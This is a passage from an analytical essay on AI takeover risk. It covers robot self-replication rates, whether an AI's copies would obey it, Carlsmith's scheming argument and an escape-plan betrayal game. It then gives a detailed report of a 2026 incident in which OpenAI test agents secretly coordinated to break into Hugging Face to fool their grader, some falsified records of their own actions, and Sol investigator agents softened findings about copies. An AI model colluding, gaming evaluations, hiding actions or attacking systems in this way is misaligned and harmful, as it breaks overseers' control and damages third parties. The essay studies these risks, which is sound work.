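The number of suitable robots is close to zero today, but it would not necessarily stay small for long. Robots that could build more robots, along with the factories and power stations they needed, would multiply as living things do. If there are N of them and their number doubles every T years, then after t years there will be

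N × 2^(t/T)

Ten doublings multiply the number by 1,024, so a million robots would become about a billion in ten years if the doubling time T were one year, and in thirty years if it were three. An AI that had to wait for a billion robots would depend on people for a few election cycles in the first case and for a generation in the second.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, T. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages of AI-driven industrial growth. In the first, AI directs human workers. More productive workers might double physical output, better-run organizations might triple it, and a larger manual workforce might double it again. Together, these gains would multiply output by twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about ten. In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and the system of factories and robots copies itself about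 once a year. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things almost atom by atom.

The first stage matters most for the takeover threshold. Humans would still do the physical work, but an AI would direct them, and if the estimate is right they would produce about ten times as much. That gain would give them a strong reason not to switch the AI off, though they could still stop work if they discovered that it was hostile.

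Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organization, reaches a similar figure using data on American industry in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, he uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to calculate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free.

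As a much simplified example, suppose that factories worth $100 billion produce $100 billion of new factories and equipment a year, after allowing for materials and repairs. If all of it goes into expansion, the system doubles in a year. If they produce only $26 billion a year, it doubles in three years, because 1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 is about 2. Real economies grow far more slowly, partly because people consume most of what they produce and the number of workers is limited.

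The table compares these estimates with recent trends. The three-year figure is Denain and Rivière's average for the production of humanoids, four-legged robots, robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time for a million to become about a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Davidson and Hadshar; Binder | 10 years |
| 3 years | Average growth in production of five kinds of robot | 30 years |
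| 8 years | Industrial robots in use, growing at 9% a year | 80 years |

The two estimates of one year describe what would happen after robots could do nearly all physical work, and they don't cover when that will be. The example starts with a million robots that can make more robots without human help, but as of 2026 nobody has built even one group of machines that can do this. If the estimates are roughly right, though, people might have only about a decade between the first such machines and a very large number of them.

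Some estimates are much more extreme. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and William MacAskill, discusses the case for doubling times of a week. At that rate, a million robots would become a billion in ten weeks if nothing stopped them. The paper also discusses the limits set by natural resources, which such growth would reach very soon.

### Gearboxes, metals and permits

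A system of factories can grow only as fast as its slowest essential part. If the number of robots could double every year but the supply of chips for them doubled only every three years, growth in the number of robots would soon have to slow. Critics of fast estimates therefore look for parts of the economy that money and intelligence could not easily speed up.

Denain and Rivière found that if production of humanoid robots grew, the first shortage would probably be of precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs about six, so current production would allow at most 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry used any. Most other components are much more plentiful. Making reducers doesn't require the extraordinary precision of chip-making,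 and Chinese manufacturers are already expanding production.

Building a new factory also takes six to nine months for a fast project in China and usually two years or more in the West, though converting an old car plant can be quicker. Denain and Rivière calculate that making ten million humanoids a year would take as much factory space as about twenty of Tesla's largest plants. Building the factories would take roughly 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. A hostile AI would therefore need many people to help make its robots, though they might not know they were helping it and might think they simply had good jobs in a growing industry.

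Wartime production gives some idea of how fast industry can grow in an emergency. American output of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. The United States took four years to create a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with huge government funding. Denain and Rivière used such cases and the likely supply of parts to estimate how many robots could be made if demand suddenly became enormous at the end of 2027. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million.

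That would be far too few to replace the about 160 million soldiers and police needed to control a resisting world. At 10 million humanoids a year, making that many would take 16 years, even if none broke down. Drones could be made much faster. Denain and Rivière think production could reach 100 to 200 million a year by the same date. Drones can watch and kill people, but they are much worse at guarding prisoners or searching buildings.

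These forecasts assume that ordinary human managers run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots. They are therefore a better guide to the first few years than to what might follow.

Limits on materials and energy would probably slow the building of a billion robots but not prevent it. If each weighed 60 kilograms, they would weigh 60 million tonnes, about 3% of the world's annual steel production. If each used 500 watts on average, they would need about a seventh of the world's present electricity. The mines, factories and data centres behind them would need much more. Some materials would also be scarcer than steel. Putting a kilogram of rare-earth magnets in each robot's motors would take around four years of present world production, and new mines often take more than ten years to open. Binder argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier, which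 seems right over several decades. Over a single decade, they could easily lengthen a doubling time from one year to two or three.

Permits would have a similar effect. Suppose that a group of robot factories can make a complete copy of itself in a year, but each copy then waits two years for permits and construction. The number of factories working in year t, F(t), is then the number that were working a year earlier plus the copies begun three years earlier:

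F(t) = F(t−1) + F(t−3)

With this delay, growth eventually settles at about 47% a year, doubling every 1.8 years. A thousandfold increase would take about 18 years, compared with ten without the delay. Long waits for permission would thus give people several more years to notice a danger, but they would not prevent the growth.

A government could also refuse permission altogether. This would be a check as long as the AI had not taken over, and it would not require anyone to win a battle. But Binder argues that competition makes such restraint unstable, because a country that held back would fall behind in output and eventually in military strength. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in this race and overtake a rival that had developed advanced AI before them. If they did, the first automated industries large enough to do without people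 might belong to a dictator, who would have built them to protect himself from his own followers.

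## Whether an AI's copies would obey it

A robot army that needed no human mechanics would still need something to direct it. The argument that a superintelligence could rule without followers assumes that its copies would direct the robots and would not refuse orders or plot against the original AI, as human officials can against a ruler. If the copies did refuse or plot, the AI would depend on followers after all, and Karnofsky's 300 million copies would be a much less formidable workforce.

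In *The Economics of p(doom)*, an analysis of the risks of advanced AI, Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect a takeover to concentrate decisions in one place. They argue that clones of a "master AI algorithm" could run on all the available hardware. Even if several powerful AIs appeared at once, they think one might eventually dominate the rest. But a perfect copy of a program would not necessarily obey the original. Two copies of a chess program, for example, will play to beat each other if they are put on opposite sides.

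### The case for unity

All copies of a model start with the same weights (the numbers in its file), so if its values are in the weights, every copy starts with the same values. Human officials have betrayed rulers to protect a family, hide a fortune or favour a home province, but a copy has none of these motives.

Copies might also know one another's minds better than Hume's guards did. Each guard might obey a hated ruler only because he expected the others to. A copy could make a good guess at what the other copies thought by considering what it thought itself. That would help copies act together against the people who made them, but also help them desert a leader they had all come to reject.

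*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether an AI might behave well in training to gain power later, which Carlsmith calls scheming. He puts the chance at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation and has gone through ordinary training. In the usual account, the AI schemes to stop training from changing its aims. Carlsmith also considers accounts in which AIs work for one another, either because AIs with different aims agree to cooperate or because similar training gives them similar aims. These two possibilities worry him most among the alternatives to the usual account, though he finds several of the alternatives more speculative.

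Cooperation would be much easier for AIs that already had the same aims, because they would not have to trust one another to divide the gains. Carlsmith imagines that a model at a second-rank company foresees a widespread AI uprising in a few years. The model could hide its aims until then and join in, but so many AIs with different values would be competing for power that it might get only a small share, or nothing. A party member whom a challenger asks to help overthrow a dictator is in much the same position.

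### Aims that contain the word "I"

Copies of an AI stop being identical as soon as they start work. One might spend a year running a power station while another negotiates with a government, and they would end the year with different memories and information. If what an AI wants depends partly on its memories and information, as it does with people, the copies could come to want different things. The negotiator might favour a compromise with the government while the copy running the power station wants to cut off the government's electricity.

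Even copies that never changed could have conflicting aims. Two copies that both want a factory to make more steel share a goal, but two copies that each want their own survival do not, because each wants a different copy to survive. Carlsmith mentions "my survival" as something an AI might value even if its other values changed, and "AI empowerment" as something it might value even if the AIs that gained power had very different aims from its own. An AI that cared only about its own survival would have no reason to help a copy unless it got something in return, but one that valued AI empowerment might help any AI.

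Suppose two copies are planning to escape a company's control, and the plan has a 50% chance of working if both keep quiet. If it fails, the company will delete both. The company has promised that if only one copy reports the plan, it will keep that copy and delete the other, and there is a 90% chance that it will keep its word. If both report the plan, the company will keep one at random. The table shows the chance that each copy gets what it wants.

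| What each copy wants | Both keep quiet | Only one reports | Both report |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That I survive" | 50% for each | 90% for the informer, 0% for the other | 45% for each |
| "That at least one of us survives" | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| "That AIs escape human control" | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A copy that wants only its own survival does better by reporting an escape plan, whatever the other copy does. Its chance of survival rises from 50% to 90% if the other keeps quiet, and from zero to 45% if the other reports. Two identical copies could therefore betray each other. Copies that wanted AIs to escape human control would have no reason to report the plan. Copies that wanted at least one of them to survive would share a goal, but either would still be willing to report the plan, because informing is safer than escaping.

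However, two copies that reasoned in exactly the same way would presumably make the same choice, so neither could expect to be the only informer. Each would then be choosing between 50% and 45%, and would keep quiet. The company could change this by promising to keep both copies if both reported the plan, provided that the copies believed the promise. Copies with different memories would also be less certain that they would make the same choice.

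Some copies might have no interest in a takeover because their goals are too short-term. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that wants gold coins over the next six months but can't escape for at least a year. It would have no reason to prepare for the escape.

### Successors with other aims

An AI that improved itself would have to deal with new models as well as copies. Carlsmith imagines a future model, GPT-6, that wants an odd thing he calls data structure X. GPT-6 cannot escape, but GPT-8 will be able to. GPT-6 has a reason to help GPT-8 only if GPT-8 will also want data structure X, or something close to it.

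GPT-6 might try to pass on its aims by influencing how people train GPT-7, which would then have to do the same for GPT-8. Each time, the older model would need to know how to shape the newer one's aims, get an opportunity and avoid being caught. If each generation had an 80% chance of passing on its aims intact, the aims would have a 64% chance of lasting two generations and only about an 11% chance of lasting ten. But Carlsmith notes that similar training might give all the models similar aims without any interference.

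A superintelligence that wanted to build a more capable successor would face the same problem its makers did, which is how to make the successor share its aims. It might be much better at this than people are. If it wasn't, it would have a reason to stop improving, or at least to go slowly. This matters for Bostrom's account of how a small lead becomes decisive, because that account depends on rapid improvement. An AI with close rivals might still risk improving quickly.

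### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Some of the best evidence on how copies behave together comes from an accident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to work separately, and switched off some of their usual safeguards. Some of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and hundreds of them went on to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, an organization that tests AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. OpenAI could remove confidential material from what they published.

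*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale.

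The agents behaved in several ways as the case for unity predicts. They often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense without more context, perhaps because similar models were working on similar tasks. The agent that started the board handed its research to a newer agent that had the same task and much more of its computing budget left. While active, the newer agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues saw few explicit bargains and no sign of agents leaving the common work to others, the problem that usually keeps people from following La Boétie's advice to stop serving a tyrant.

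Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances, which makes their choice weaker evidence of devotion to the group. One with a very large budget left agreed to end its run early after concluding that its prospects were "maybe already near zero".

Other agents put their own tasks first. One prepared a risky experiment but deleted it minutes before submitting its work because the danger to its own result seemed too great. Another promised to run such an experiment, tried to put it off for two hours, and apparently gave in after a third agent pressed it to keep its word.

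No person had put any agent in charge, so the agents developed their own rules, including a right to veto one another's plans. One agent asked the board for permission to email a researcher for access to data, then dropped the idea when another agent objected. But a different agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier proposal before going ahead. Agents also complained when others changed shared files against their instructions.

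### The agents that did not join

About 500 of the agents on the board took no part in the attack, but some of them had finished or crashed before it began, so not all of them refused. A better measure comes from the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started. More than 90% of them joined, so at most 53 stayed out, though some of those that joined may have done so only briefly.

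An agent could stay out of the attack because it was busy or thought the attack would not help, but it refused only if it understood what the others were doing and decided against it. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused after noticing that another agent's uploads were malicious. Many others recognized that the attack went beyond their task and joined anyway. One avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk but kept using stolen credentials.

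An agent may also refuse without reporting anything. A search of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions found only three to six agents that had considered alerting people, and none of them tried. Some thought it was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.

The proportion that stayed out was similar to Browning's estimate that perhaps 10% of the policemen at Józefów did not become killers. Breaking into a company's servers is not comparable to mass murder, and the policemen had orders from their commander. But in both cases, those who held back did not stop the others.

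### What drove the agents

The agents did not set out to attack anyone. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board, because they had longer to look for a way around the problem.

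Many agents wanted to fool the program that would mark their work, and hoped to learn how the program worked from data at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting access to the marking program or information about it, and only 21 as wanting to help the other agents. An agent could have several reasons, and the researchers did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

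Training had also encouraged the agents to cooperate. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official tool, and it thinks this habit carried over to agents that did not have the tool. In May, an agent that could not get a file had left a note asking other agents to upload it. Over part of the research model's training, serious cases of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data, increased sharply, though unauthorized communication overall did not become much more common.

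In an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so. The records fit this explanation well. Copies of two different models worked together, so cooperating did not require identical weights, and agents with solvable tasks seem to have had little involvement with the board.

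The incident is therefore strong evidence that copies with the same problem can organize themselves quickly without human direction, but much weaker evidence that they are loyal to one another. Cooperating only while it helped with a task was enough for an attack that lasted a few days, but a regime has to hold together for years.

### Copies that investigated copies

The investigation also informally tested whether a model would report on its own copies. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol search them for twelve kinds of behaviour, including attacks on Hugging Face, deception and attempts to warn people. Most of the transcripts came from the internal research model, but more than 120 came from other copies of Sol.

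The Sol investigators did report misconduct, including the roughly 700 attackers and 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. But they often took the point of view of the agents they were studying. One investigator described a deceptive change that an agent had proposed to Hugging Face's code, but did not make clear that the change was malicious. A second Sol agent, asked by the researchers to review the case, suggested that the first might have made the change sound too worrying, since other agents on the board had approved it. The researchers did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

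Some copies of Sol helped to attack Hugging Face, while others helped to expose the attack. The two groups had different jobs, which seems to have mattered more than their shared weights. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to break into computer systems during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. So people may be able to set copies of present models to watch one another, but a superintelligence with firm aims of its own might ignore its instructions.

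### Loyalty without payment

Regime insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators in Svolik's count. Dictators spend heavily to prevent this, paying supporters and having rival security forces watch one another. An AI whose copies all wanted the same outcome would need to do neither, since nobody could bribe them. But if the copies wanted to keep running, the AI would have to reward their loyalty with computing time, and a rival with more computers might offer them more.

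If an AI relied on its own copies, all of them could turn on it at once, as could a ruler's machines if they shared a flaw. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 human guards, each with an independent 1% chance of turning against him in a given year. He should expect about ten traitors that year, and the other 990 guards can arrest them. If his guards are instead 1,000 copies of an AI, with a shared flaw that has a 1% chance each year of turning them all against him, he will probably go decades without a traitor before all 1,000 turn at once.

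The agents in July shared a mistake of this kind. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the marking program would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not included that check. Hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got full marks with answers they had worked out within hours of starting the board.

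They also depended on the same machines. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, probably because an outside process ended their runs. By then, all eleven of the attack's most important coordinators had stopped, and activity on the board fell sharply.

People who had the AI's weights could look for a flaw shared by all its copies. They could try thousands of arguments or forged messages on their own copy until one worked, then use it against the others. Nobody who plotted against Stalin could practise on a duplicate of his bodyguard. But this would work only while people had the current weights and enough time to study them, and an AI that had taken over could change its weights.

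The copies could also learn to protect themselves against forgery. At first, any agent could post on the July board under another's name. After one did so by accident, agents began using cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message. At least 19 had adopted them by the end of 13 July, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The AI would be better protected if it ran several different models, as armies could do to guard against hidden loyalties. But different models might have different aims, and the AI would then have to secure their loyalty, as a tyrant does with his followers.

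## How much worse the outcome could be

An AI that had to secure the loyalty of its own models would rule much as a tyrant does, but the outcome could still be far worse because some of the limits on human tyrants might not apply to it. Tyrants die, face foreign rivals, need living subjects to tax and command, and want things that only other people can give them. Hitler and Stalin killed roughly 21 million people despite these limits, and might have killed many more without them.

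### Death and succession

The economist Bryan Caplan considers in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) whether a totalitarian state, one that tries to control nearly every part of its subjects' lives, could last for centuries. The best-known totalitarian states did not last that long. In extracts posted on Econlib (2005), he points out that Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich fell in less than thirteen years. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and life in China became much more normal after Mao's death. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky. If it was luck, future dictators could learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

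He concludes that succession is the key to a long-lived regime. In another Econlib post, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, he argues that revolutions bring bloodthirsty true believers to power, and that a country's prospects stay bleak until that whole generation has died. They can stay bleak for longer, as in North Korea, where the Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has twice passed power from father to son without giving up totalitarian rule.

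Some rulers have tried to avoid the problem by extending their lives. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, recounts that Kim Il-Sung, North Korea's founder, received blood transfusions from young Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on longevity research, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink.

An AI would not age, so its subjects could not outlive it. But its aims might change as it learned, which could have much the same effect as a new ruler. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that an institution run by AI could prevent this and pursue almost any set of values for millions of years. It would need to do four things:

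1. It would store its values in a digital mind, keep copies in many places and use error correction to repair any damage to the files.
2. It would have AI do all the work it needed to survive.
3. Before an important decision, it would start fresh copies of the original mind, which had had no chance to change, and ask them what to do.
4. It would keep enough military and economic power to stop anyone from interfering.

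If the copies had slightly different experiences, they could also vote, which would cancel out random changes. If each of 11 copies had an independent 10% chance of judging a question wrongly, the chance that most of them would be wrong is about 0.03%. But voting would not correct a flaw that all the copies shared.

Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that such an institution is feasible, and they assume that people have learned how to give an AI the values they intend. A dictator might have such an AI, but a misaligned AI would first have to work out how to build one, which its own makers failed to do.

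Other writers are less sure about lock-in. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky calls it one of the weakest parts of his argument that this century may be the most important in history, and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill takes the idea seriously. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, 2025), he expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. Most of that fall would come from things other than extinction or a loss of control to AI. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists some of them, including a global concentration of power and the first immortal beings, who might be human.

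A regime could last a million years without planning that far ahead. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) describes how a short period of entrenchment can turn into a longer one. For instance, a world government that was secure for twenty years could use that time to develop better surveillance, which might keep it secure for the next hundred.

### Foreign rivals

Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany, Fascist rule in Italy, and the rule of the Khmer Rouge, who had murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. Rivals can also weaken a totalitarian state without invading it. In Caplan's account, a regime that wants loyal successors should shield them from news of freer and richer countries, but it will then fall behind those countries. If its future leaders do learn about them, they may lose faith in the system, as many Soviet officials did.

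An AI's copies would probably not be tempted by foreign goods, but the AI would face a similar dilemma if learning could change its aims. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that a very cautious institution could forbid any reasoning that might alter its values, and even stop all technological progress. It could do this safely only if nobody else was making progress, because otherwise it would eventually lose to rival AIs or well-armed human governments that kept learning.

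An AI that had defeated all its rivals would no longer have this problem. According to Finnveden and colleagues, the main threats to such a dominant institution would be alien civilizations and the universe eventually running out of usable resources. A human who ruled the whole world through obedient AI would be almost as secure. No ruler has come close to ruling the whole world. The British Empire held about a quarter of the world's land and people at its peak, and about a third of humanity lived under communist governments in the mid-1980s.

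Caplan therefore considers world government the main political danger, and fear of other catastrophes could help bring it about. To stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, governments might set up an international body with power to inspect every large data centre, and a future dictator could take that body over. 80,000 Hours accepts that this is a serious risk but thinks that managing catastrophic dangers may require strong international institutions, and says it does not know how to weigh one against the other.

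### What subjects are for

A tyrant needs living subjects, which limits how many of them he will kill. Economists express this with the "stationary bandit" model, which Caplan uses to begin his teaching on dictatorship in *Lecture 7*. A bandit passing through a village takes everything, but one who stays and robs the same people every year gains more if he leaves them enough to keep producing.

Suppose that the villagers produce goods worth 100 when nobody taxes them, and that they work less as the tax rate t goes up, so that they produce 100 × (1 − t). The bandit's income is

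100 × t × (1 − t)

His income is highest at a tax rate of 50%, when the villagers produce 50 and he takes 25. If he takes everything, they stop working and he gets nothing. If machines using the same land and electricity could produce 200, keeping the villagers would cost him 175 a year. He would get rid of them if he cared only about income.

An AI would have this reason to keep people alive only until it crossed the self-sufficiency threshold. A human ruler with enough obedient machines would lose this reason too. But tyrants have seldom cared only about income. According to the abstract of *The totalitarian threat*, totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and only a small fraction of their brutality was necessary to keep them in power. Caplan thinks that most of the brutality served to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants.

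A ruler who wants willing servants has to keep some people alive, and many of his subjects can survive by obeying him. Obedience did not help the Jews of Europe, because Hitler wanted them dead however they behaved. Obedience might not help anyone under a misaligned AI that was indifferent to whether people lived. Such an AI might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, as humans wiped out the passenger pigeon, or leave them alone if doing so barely interfered with its goals. Nobody can say which is more likely without knowing those goals.

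### Needing other people

Even a tyrant who did not need workers might want company. In an online discussion titled *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader listed the advantages of being ruled by Stalin rather than by Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips. Stalin wants people to love and admire him, so he has a reason to keep some of them around. He also has to sleep, he has only one body, which an assassin can reach, and his children may turn out kinder than he is.

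Another reader replied that this list fits past tyrants better than future ones, because a human with very advanced AI might overcome most of these limits. His machines would work while he slept and protect him from assassins, and medicine might keep him alive indefinitely.

The remaining restraint is the need for love and admiration, and two of the readers disagreed about how much protection it offers. One argued that most human desires, apart from physical ones, are about other people. Whether a ruler wants affection or wants everyone to cower before him, he needs people to exist. The other answered that Hitler spared his inner circle because he depended on it. If he could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he preferred, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity, and AI companions might have pleased him more than human ones.

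This is speculation on both sides, since no ruler has ever had such power. But if a tyrant left 5% of humanity alive, about 400 million people would survive, and their descendants might one day be free. Extinction rules that out, and the difference matters even if life under the tyrant would be miserable for a very long time.

### Whether intelligence improves morals

An indifferent AI would be much less of a worry if great intelligence tended to make a mind more moral. But Bostrom and Pinker hold that any goal can go with any level of intelligence, a view known as the orthogonality thesis, which gives no reason to expect that tendency.

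The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on AI safety at OpenAI, rejected the form of this thesis that matters in practice in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023). His first reason was emotional. Being told to fear an alien because it is so clever reminded him of school bullies, and of Mao and Pol Pot, who sent intellectuals to labour in the fields. He had spent his life opposing people who thought that way and did not want to join them.

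This is a weak argument about AI, because Pol Pot's victims were defenceless people who posed no threat to Cambodia, while it is disputed whether a superintelligence would be a threat. Aaronson seems to recognize this weakness, since he offers the argument only as an answer to a question about his feelings.

Aaronson's second, more substantial reason is that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He credits it with helping to end slavery and emancipate women. A paperclip-making AI would have to understand moral philosophy better than any human to deceive us, yet never use that understanding to question its own purpose. He thinks this is possible but doubts it would happen easily.

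He also treats the Second World War as a huge test of the orthogonality thesis. The Allies had most of the great scientists, partly because many had fled Hitler, while the professors who became Nazis were mostly mediocre. So the more moral side won partly because it attracted cleverer people.

The test is less clear than Aaronson makes it sound. Many of the scientists who fled were Jewish, and they left because the Nazis persecuted them, whatever they thought about ethics. Stalin was also on the winning side, and his army did most of the fighting against Germany on land. Intelligent people worked for Hitler, too. Eight of the fifteen men at the Wannsee Conference, where officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, had doctorates.

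Defenders of the orthogonality thesis would add that knowing what is right is different from wanting to do it. An AI that wanted paperclips might consider adopting a kinder goal, but it would judge the change by its current goal and reject it, because a kinder AI would make fewer paperclips. This is a good argument about a mind with one fixed goal. Aaronson replies that powerful AIs may not have one, since neither people nor present AI models do. If an AI had several vague goals, including the pursuit of wisdom, reflection might change the others. Deutsch expects AGIs to take on the values of the society that raised them, which also requires goals that can change.

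By 2025 Aaronson had become more worried. In a post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that AI models had already lied to people in pursuit of a goal and cheated on their own evaluations, as Yudkowsky had warned. He concluded that governments needed to be more cautious, and said he wished he had reached this position earlier. But he had not accepted the orthogonality thesis. He still did not know whether an AI's goals would be independent of its abilities in the way that matters, and he suspected that practical obstacles would slow down an AI trying to cover the Earth in tiny machines.

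A reader of the post suggested that making paperclips and curing diseases would both require factories and scientific research, so an AI with either goal would do many of the same things. Aaronson agreed, but pointed out that people who fear AI believe this too. An AI that builds laboratories and power stations may seem to share our aims until it has finished building them.

### A cruel ruler or an indifferent one

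If intelligence doesn't guarantee good morals in an AI, it doesn't guarantee them in a human ruler either. In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than one by a person using AI.

Davidson first observes that today's AI models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for selfishness and cruelty, whereas AI companies try to reward only good behaviour and can watch a model far more closely than any parent can watch a child. But neither the average AI nor the average person would seize power, so instead of comparing them, he asks what kind of AI and what kind of human would.

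Suppose we could score how good a mind's values are, and only minds scoring below 30 would seize power. Human and AI scores both follow bell curves, but the AI scores are more spread out because we are much less certain about AI.

| | Average score | Standard deviation | Share scoring below 30 | Average score of that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50 | 10 | 2% | 26 |
| AIs | 60 | 30 | 16% | 14 |

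The average AI in this example is better than the average human, but the average AI that seizes power is much worse than the average human who does. Davidson qualifies the argument by saying that whether a mind seizes power depends less on how good its goals are than on whether it respects laws and other people's rights. An AI might want good things for humanity and still take over to bring them about. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that people had failed to make the AI accept human control, but only moderate evidence that its goals were bad.

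A person willing to seize the world is also more likely than most to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. He may want revenge or enjoy hurting people, which Davidson thinks is much less likely of an AI with strange values. One reader who discussed the note argued that few AIs would have a reason to make people suffer, because doing so is not a useful step towards most goals. Humans, by contrast, have a history of torture, religious persecution and blood feuds. However, some dictators are cruel because cruelty keeps them in power, and one who was completely secure might stop.

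Davidson's critics mostly attacked his confidence in AI's values. One noted that AI systems often learn something other than what their trainers intended. Researchers trained a program to identify tumours, but it learned to identify rulers, apparently because the two appeared together in the images. Other critics thought that a well-behaved model might be scheming, in Carlsmith's sense. Davidson himself worries that future models will learn mostly by completing tasks that a computer marks, which rewards productivity more than kindness.

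Several readers thought the comparison depended entirely on how hard it is to give an AI good values. If it is fairly easy, an AI that took over would probably have most of the values its makers wanted, and Davidson could well be right. If it is very hard, the AI's goals could be almost anything, and many possible goals would lead to human extinction, which hardly any competent human wants. A critic of the note granted that a human would be more frightening than an AI with the same power, but expected an AI to have much more.

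This dispute is about values as well as facts. An indifferent AI is more likely to kill everyone, while a cruel human is more likely to keep people alive and make them suffer. Caplan has suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. Someone who agrees should fear the human more, even if the human would kill far fewer people.

### A 1% chance of killing everyone

One way to compare a large, unlikely disaster with a smaller, more likely one is to multiply the number of deaths by their probability. The result is the expected loss. An AI with a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive has an expected loss of

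0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 deaths

That is nearly four times as many people as Hitler and Stalin killed between them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a future tyrant kills 20 million people this century. The expected loss is then 10 million deaths. The table shows how this compares with the expected loss from AI, depending on the chance that an AI kills everyone in the same period.

| Chance that an AI kills everyone | Expected deaths | Compared with the tyrant |
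|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 80 times as many |
| 1% | 80 million | 8 times as many |
| 0.125% (1 in 800) | 10 million | The same |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 800,000 | About one-twelfth as many |
| 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 8,000 | Less than a thousandth as many |

On these assumptions, AI is the greater threat if the chance of extinction is above 1 in 800. The figures for the tyrant are invented, and a ruler with machine followers might kill far more than 20 million people, which would raise this threshold.

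Counting future generations changes the result much more. In an example recounted in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would end human history.

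In *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good as deaths prevented*, Karnofsky asks how many lives would be lost if humanity went extinct. The answer might be the 8 billion alive now, 80 billion over the next ten generations, or 625 quadrillion, one estimate of how many people could ever be born. With the last figure, the break-even chance falls from 1 in 800 to about 1 in 60 billion, and almost any story about how AI might kill everyone would outweigh every dictator in history.

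Many people take this as a sign that the reasoning is flawed. Nobody can tell whether the chance of an event that has never happened is one in a billion or one in a quadrillion, yet the expected loss is a million times smaller in the second case. One of Aaronson's readers objected that such arguments rest on the assumption that whatever people can imagine is possible, and that governments should not base policy on that.

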